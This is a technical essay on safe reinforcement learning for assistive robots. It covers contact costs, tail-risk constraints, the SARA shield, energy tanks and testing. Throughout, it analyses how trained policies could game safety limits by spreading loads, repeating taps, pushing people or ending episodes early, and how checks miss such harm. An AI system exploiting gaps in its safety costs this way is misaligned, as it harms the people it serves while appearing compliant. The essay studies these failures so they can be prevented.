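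Ten runs are worth doing because training results vary so much. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three runs and 22% with five. With ten, the figure ranged from about 5% on their easiest tasks to 30% on their hardest. A test of this size could probably detect a doubling of harm but might miss a 10% rise.

| Result in the "limits and speed" version | What it would mean |
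|---|---|
| Dressing gets faster, contact stays within the limits, and harm rises with training. Harm is much lower without the reward for speed. | Evidence for gaming |
| Harm stays flat or falls, although the version with harm as the goal found many ways to cause it. | Evidence against gaming: the limits allow harm, but this task does not favor it |
| Even the version with harm as the goal causes very little. | Evidence against gaming: the limits probably protect people in this task, unless training failed to find the harmful behavior |
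| Harm is high from the start and does not depend on the reward for speed. | A limit that is too high, or a task that needs the force |
| The robot breaks the limits, or stops dressing the person. | No evidence either way |

The last row follows Wachi and colleagues' definition of safety hacking, which excludes systems that return nothing. So a robot that holds the gown out of reach does not count as gaming the limits, even though it is useless.

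The case for gaming would be stronger if the "limits plus harm" version dressed people almost as fast with much less harm. That would show that a safer method existed and that training with the contact limits alone had not found it. The harm should also appear when the same policies run in a second physics engine, since a false contact in the first could knock a simulated person over.

A negative result would apply mainly to dressing and would be weak evidence about a robot that has to get through a crowded kitchen, where pushing may save more time. Researchers would need to check a positive result with a real robot and an instrumented dummy, because the simulation only approximates a person's balance, joints and skin.

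## Which costs and checks would close the gaps?

If such a test found gaming, the natural fix would be to measure the harm that the contact cost leaves out and add it to that cost. No single measure covers all three routes. The table shows which routes each of six candidate measures would detect.

| Measure | Spreading the load | Repeating brief contacts | Pushing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force at one contact | No | No | Only with a very low limit |
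| Peak pressure | No, spreading lowers it | No | No |
| Impulse | Partly | Partly | Yes, over a short window |
| Cumulative damage | No | Yes, if the constants are known | No |
| Net force over the whole body | Partly, but it misses a squeeze | No | Partly, because duration matters too |
| Disturbance of balance | No | Only if the taps make someone step | Yes for falls, no for strained joints |

Peak force and pressure describe one contact at its worst moment, so they don't change when there are more contacts or longer ones. A low enough force limit would stop many pushes, since pulls of about 46 N made the older volunteers in the balance study take a step, but it would also prevent a lot of useful help. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* reproduces the standard's body model, which puts the mass of a whole arm at 5.6 kg. Holding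 up a limp arm by the wrist takes about half its weight, or 27 N, so a 30 N limit would leave a margin of only about 3 N.

A cost on total impulse would penalize helpful contact as well as pushes, taps and long loads. Holding up that wrist for a minute delivers about 1,600 N s, twice as much as the 240 taps of 100 N. Counting only recent impulse works better, at least for pushes. Suppose the cost covers horizontal impulse over the last second, with a budget of 10 N s, just below the lowest average stepping threshold in the balance experiments. The 100 N push would exceed that budget after a tenth of a second, while a hand guiding someone with a steady 5 N would stay within it.

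The cumulative damage sum responds to repetition, but it needs tolerance values for living tissue that nobody has measured properly. Net force, the vector sum of all the forces the robot applies to the person, determines how quickly the person accelerates, but it doesn't capture squeezing because forces from opposite sides cancel out. For a spread load, the program should instead add up the magnitudes of the forces on the chest and abdomen and track how long they last, because breathing can get harder the longer the load stays on.

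A balance cost could use the distance from a person's extrapolated centre of mass to the edge of their feet, but it would wrongly penalise some safe assistance. When a robot helps someone rise from a chair, that point is often outside their feet, and they are safe as long as the robot holds on.

Each measure makes demands on sensors and simulators, and each leaves a policy some way to score well without being safer:

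| Measure | What a real robot needs | What a simulation needs | How a policy could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force | Force sensing on every link | Forces read at every physics step | Add contacts or prolong them |
| Pressure | Tactile skin that measures area | Soft tissue and realistic robot shapes | Widen the contact |
| Impulse | The direction of each force, and a clock | A body that moves when pushed | Push just under the budget in every window |
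| Cumulative damage | A map of past contacts on each person's skin | The same map, with tissue tolerances | Tap a few centimetres away |
| Net force | Readings from every link, or a force sensor under the robot's base | Contacts on the whole body | Squeeze from both sides |
| Balance | Cameras or floor sensors that track the body and feet | A person who resists, steps and falls | Grip the person so tightly that they cannot sway |

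Current experiments fall short of this. In the handover trials by Mulkana and colleagues, one sensor at the robot's wrist took 250 readings a second, a quarter of the rate that the COVR protocol requires. It would not have detected the robot's forearm resting on the participant.

### Limiting the worst episodes

A better cost still does little for the person whom the robot hits on a bad day if training constrains only the average. Researchers can constrain the tail instead. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

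CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here C is an episode's total cost, and F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states the constraint as CVaR_α ≤ β, where β is the budget.

In the earlier example, policy A exceeds the force limit by 3 N in every episode, and policy B exceeds it by 190 N in one episode out of 100. B met the budget on the average excess, but A did not. With α = 0.1, A has a CVaR of 3 N. B's worst ten episodes contain one excess of 190 N and nine zeros, so its CVaR is 19 N. With a tail budget of 5 N, A meets the budget and B does not.

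*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods of this kind broke their constraints less often than methods that constrain the average. The newest results, from Tetteh and Fleming, are less encouraging. They tried four stronger kinds of constraint, in 38 training runs, on the navigation tasks where their policies had such high costs in the worst episodes. As the constraints tightened, the policies stopped doing the task, and the worst tenth of episodes on the main task still had a cost of over 130 against a budget of 25.

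Tetteh and Fleming got much better results on running tasks. With a cost for exceeding a set speed, one method kept the tail within budget in every training run for three of four simulated robots, and the robots still ran well. They found tail control only where policies often produced episodes that were both safe and successful. Nearly all episodes met both conditions for two of the running robots, but only 7% did on one navigation task. They caution that every success was in running and every failure in navigation, so some other difference between the tasks may explain the results.

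Dressing someone is probably closer to the navigation tasks than to running, where the runner can stay just under a speed limit. A dressing robot has to work right next to the body it must not hurt.

A tail constraint also does nothing about sub-threshold contact if the cost counts only force above the limits.

### How SARA shield checks a movement

Training can lower the chance of a dangerous movement, but a shield can block one as the robot is about to make it. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe SARA shield, which accepts movements from any policy and checks each of them before the robot carries it out. In every control cycle it does the following:

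1. It turns the policy's action into a planned movement for one time step, and adds a braking movement that stops the robot on the same path.
2. It works out every place that each robot link and each part of the person's body could reach in that time. The calculation assumes that people move at up to 1.6 m/s and allows for measurement errors and delays.
3. If none of these places overlap, it approves the movement.
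4. If some overlap, it checks whether the robot could clamp the body part against a wall, a table or another link. It can rule this out if, for example, the gap is wider than the body part.
5. It compares the link's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, that robot shape and that type of contact.
6. If the energy is below the limit, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking movement that passed the check.

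The robot starts at rest and always has an approved way to stop, so the guarantee carries over from one step to the next. The guarantee depends on tracking the person reliably and knowing every fixed object that could trap them.

The limits for blunt contact come from ISO: 1.6 J for the chest, 0.49 J for the hand and 0.11 J for the face. They are force limits in another form. A chest with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m pushes back with 280 N, the limit for brief contact, when it has absorbed

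280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 J

The limits for sharp shapes come from experiments on skin damage. An edge that might clamp someone is limited to 0.02 J. But a wedge is allowed to hit a free hand with 2.0 J, four times the limit for a blunt surface, because the wedge limit is meant to prevent injury, while the blunt limit is based on pain.

To test clamping, the team ran a real robot arm into a certified force gauge. They tried four shapes against settings for five body parts, five times each, and none of the 100 readings exceeded its limit. To test free contact, they had the arm strike a pendulum and calculated the energy from the height of the swing. Every result was below the set limit, but this is weaker evidence because a pendulum that absorbs only part of the robot's energy also gives a low reading. The pendulum tests also stopped at 0.7 J, less than half the limit for the chest.

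The shield slows the robot only a little. In simulations with recorded movements of six people, the robot covered 93% of the path it would have covered without a shield. With a method that stops the robot before any contact, it covered 59%.

### Energy barriers and energy tanks

Mulkana and colleagues used a simpler shield, an energy barrier, when they moved their learned handover policy to a real arm. The program first smooths the policy's commands, then calculates the kinetic energy, ½mv², using an assumed mass of 0.93 kg. It slows the movement, without changing its direction, only when the energy exceeds a limit of 0.30 J, which corresponds to a speed of about 0.80 m/s.

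The paper states that this budget keeps the contact force below 50 N. But under the standard's spring model, with a hand stiffness of 75 N/mm, a robot at the energy limit would hit a free hand with about 130 N and a trapped one with about 210 N. Keeping the force on a trapped hand below 50 N would require a budget of about 0.017 J. The forces in the trials stayed under 10 N, so the policy and the careful participants probably did more than the barrier to keep them low.

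An energy tank tracks how much energy a controller may still use. The motors draw on the tank, and when it runs low, the controller has to weaken or drop its commands. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes such tanks as a complement to force limits, because they regulate how much energy the robot puts into its surroundings. Whether a tank stops a long push depends on how it refills.

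*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes an energy tank designed to keep a robot's kinetic energy below the ISO limit. The energy in the tank and the robot's kinetic energy have a constant sum. When the robot loses energy to a person it pushes, the controller adds that amount to the tank, and the motors can use it again. Near a chest, the robot's kinetic energy stays at or below 1.6 J, but the robot can transfer 1.6 J to the person repeatedly. In simulation, the tank let the robot exceed the standard's speed limit for much of the movement, and slowed it in one posture where the speed limit alone would have allowed too much energy.

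The tank in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) only drains. At each step, the controller multiplies the policy's command by a factor γ, where

γ ≤ min(1, P_max / p, E / (p Δt))

Here p is the power the command would use, P_max is the highest power allowed, E is the energy left in the tank and Δt is the length of the step. The tank then loses γ p Δt. This caps both the power and the total work.

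A tank like this could stop a shove early. If nothing resists, the half-second push of 100 N does about 17 J of work on a 75 kg person. With 2 J in the tank, the push would end after 2 cm, leaving the person moving at 0.23 m/s, slightly less than the speed implied by the older volunteers' average threshold for backward pulls. But the same 2 J would lift a limp 5.6 kg arm less than 4 cm, and raising it 30 cm takes 16 J.

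In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) warn that starting the tank with a very large amount of energy still satisfies the formal stability proof but provides no real safety. They propose learning from simulation how much energy the task needs and starting with about that much, so that an empty tank also signals that something has gone wrong.

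Training a policy with energy limits helps, even when a filter enforces them afterward. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, studied a robot arm that finds its way through a maze by touching the walls. A policy trained without energy limits easily broke them when deployed. A filter can prevent this, but it may disrupt the task because the policy has not learned to work with it. Training with the limits and keeping the filter guaranteed that the limits held and used energy more efficiently.

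### What shields inherit from the limits

A shield enforces whatever rule its designer chose. SARA shield compares each possible contact with a limit and keeps no record of earlier contacts, so it would allow all 240 taps if each stayed under 1.6 J. It also checks each robot link separately. When the robot might clamp several body parts together, such as both hands, the shield applies the lowest of their limits, but it never adds up the load on the person's body.

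Thumm and colleagues' main check does not cover sustained force, which they leave to a separate reaction scheme. They treat the sustained phase as negligible when the person is free to move. That is reasonable for tissue injury, but because the person is free to move, a steady push can move them.

Limits on speed and energy still give some protection that a force limit lacks, because a robot cannot push someone faster than it is moving. With a cap of 1.6 J, a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg reaches at most 0.52 m/s, whereas the unresisted 100 N push would have brought the person to 0.67 m/s. By the balance calculation, 0.52 m/s alone still shifts the extrapolated centre of mass by about 16 cm, which is past the toes. At a fixed 0.25 m/s the shift is 8 cm, which keeps it over the foot, and the person also has more time to step.

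Unlike a fixed speed limit, a speed cap that engineers derive from the force limit can later rise. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* describes a controller that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, so the standard's formula permits a higher speed. For contact with the chest, cutting the arm's effective mass from 12 to 6 kg raises the permitted speed by a third.

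Kinetic energy is also the wrong quantity to limit when a robot leans on someone. A motionless arm has none, however hard it presses, so an energy barrier would let it stay on a person's chest for ten minutes. A draining tank would limit how far the arm could press in, but it would do little to limit how long the pressure lasted, because the arm does no further work once it has compressed the flesh.

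### When a cost measures the gap exactly

Osei's cleaning gridworld shows the best that an added cost can do. The cost there was one point for each piece of dirt that the agent covered or was still carrying at the end, and it satisfies this equation for every policy and every episode:

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost

The proof goes through the pieces of dirt one at a time. A covered piece, or one that the agent picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to both the proxy and the cost. A piece that reaches the bin adds 1 to both the proxy and the true reward. No other outcome changes any of the totals, and the agent can carry only one piece at a time, so nothing counts twice.

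A hard cap K on the cost therefore guarantees a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K in every episode. Osei trained with a fixed penalty of 2 points per unit of cost rather than a hard cap.

The penalty removed the covering but, contrary to the paper's claim, did not fully remove the other exploit. The retrained agent's totals are 3 = 2 + 1, and since it covered nothing, the 1 must be a piece it was still carrying at the end. The original agent's totals are 2 = 0 + 2. Both agents finished with the same sensor reading on the same layout, so their gains should have matched. At least one of the printed totals therefore looks wrong, though neither problem affects the proof.

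The equation holds because Osei built the world and could list everything that can happen to a piece of dirt, but nobody can write such a list for a human body. A robot might pinch a nerve, pull on a catheter or frighten someone into stepping backward, and any harm missing from the list would raise the task reward without raising the cost. Osei also notes that the argument fails if one action can both advance and undermine the true objective. Many assistive actions do both. For example, pulling on a patient's arm can strain their shoulder while helping them stand.

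### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers who cannot list every harm can at least limit how far training moves a robot away from behavior they trust. The reference might be a slow, hand-written controller or a policy that copies experienced carers. Wachi and colleagues, who defined safety hacking, proved a bound for this approach. Let κ be the share of the reference policy's permitted behaviors that are unsafe. Then the new policy's probability of unsafe behavior satisfies

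|P(unsafe) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

C measures how strongly the new policy concentrates on some of the reference's behaviors. It is 1 if the two policies are the same and 2 if, for example, the new policy drops half of the behaviors and doubles the probability of the rest. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the chance of an unsafe choice is at most 11%, however many candidates the system searches. Without such control, the chance was at least 63% in the earlier example with 100 samples.

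The bound limits how much optimization can amplify unsafe behavior, but it cannot remove any already in the reference. If the carers sometimes lean on patients, the robot may too. Wachi and colleagues also found that staying close to the reference is not safer for every reward.

A robot's small departures compound over many steps. If C is 1.01 at each step and the departures are independent, the overall C reaches 4.4 over 150 steps, and the bound for κ = 1% rises to almost 20%. A trusted movement may also be less safe on different hardware, since a stiff metal arm can press much harder than a carer's hand when following the same path.

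### Checks that stay out of training

Some measures of harm are more useful as tests than as costs. If training doesn't use a measure of how far a shoulder twists, it doesn't directly reward a policy for finding postures in which the simulator underestimates the twist. After training, Tetteh and Fleming checked the policies against the same cost used in training, so the check could reveal rare violations but not harms that the cost left out.

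A held-out test becomes less reliable as engineers try more policies on it. If each harmful policy has a 5% chance of passing by luck and engineers retrain until one passes, the chance that at least one of the first 20 harmful policies passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Engineers can reduce this risk by using one set of measures to choose between policies and keeping another for a single final test.

Tests with too few trials can also miss rare high forces. The 360 real handovers by Mulkana and colleagues produced no force above 10 N. If the trials were independent, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate of exceeding 10 N above about 0.8%. But each of the twelve participants did 30 trials, so the uncertainty is larger. At a rate of 0.8%, a care robot that made 50 contacts a day would exceed 10 N about once every two and a half days.

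In adversarial testing, engineers search for failures by freezing the robot's policy and training a second policy to control the simulated person. The second policy earns a reward for every stumble, twisted joint or sustained load on the chest, and the search covers only the harms included in that reward. Training might reveal that the robot pulls harder when someone stiffens an elbow, or that it keeps pushing when they step back. The person's movements need realistic limits, or the second policy will learn to throw the simulated person at the robot. It will also exploit errors in the simulator's physics, so engineers should replay the failures in another simulator or with an instrumented dummy.

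People can report harms that nobody thought to measure, such as a rough sleeve or an arm that comes too close to the face. Mulkana and colleagues plan to collect participants' own assessments. They measured noticeably different forces across participants, some of whom consistently let the robot press harder.

The people least able to move away from a robot may also be unable to give these reports, and polite volunteers may not complain. Ratings are also too scarce to guide millions of training steps. A model could be trained to predict them, but the policy could learn to exploit its scores too, so it is safer to reserve at least some human ratings for testing.

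### The price of caution

Each added penalty reduces the reward for helping relative to doing nothing. Clegg's dressing robot held the gown out of reach when it trained with a strong force penalty from the start. Mulkana and colleagues' robot showed a milder effect, becoming overly cautious when they doubled the weight on safety without terms for smooth or well-timed movement. Shields can also interfere with the task. In 30 reaching trials on the real arm, only half ended within 1 cm of the target, partly because the energy barrier suppressed small corrections near the end.

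A robot can also harm people by failing to help them. A patient who isn't turned in bed may develop pressure sores, and someone who gets no support on the way to the bathroom may fall. A cost that counts only harm from contact gives a perfect score to a robot that does nothing. Anyone testing a safer policy therefore has to report how often the robot completed the task.

New terms can also create new loopholes. Zhang and colleagues end a training episode as soon as the robot breaks a force or energy limit, and their reward subtracts points at every step for distance from the goal. A robot far from the goal could therefore lose fewer points by emptying its energy tank early to end the episode. They do not report this behavior, but designers can guard against it by making the penalty for ending early larger than the penalties the robot would avoid.

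Separate budgets are safer than one weighted sum, in which a gentler grip could offset a harder shove. But each extra budget rules out more behavior, and with enough of them training may find no useful policy that satisfies them all. The choice of budgets should therefore depend on the task. A robot that fetches things in a kitchen has little reason to move anyone, so a strict limit on horizontal impulse and a low fixed speed would barely hinder its work. A robot that lifts patients has to apply large forces for a long time, so it needs limits on where the load falls and how long it stays there.
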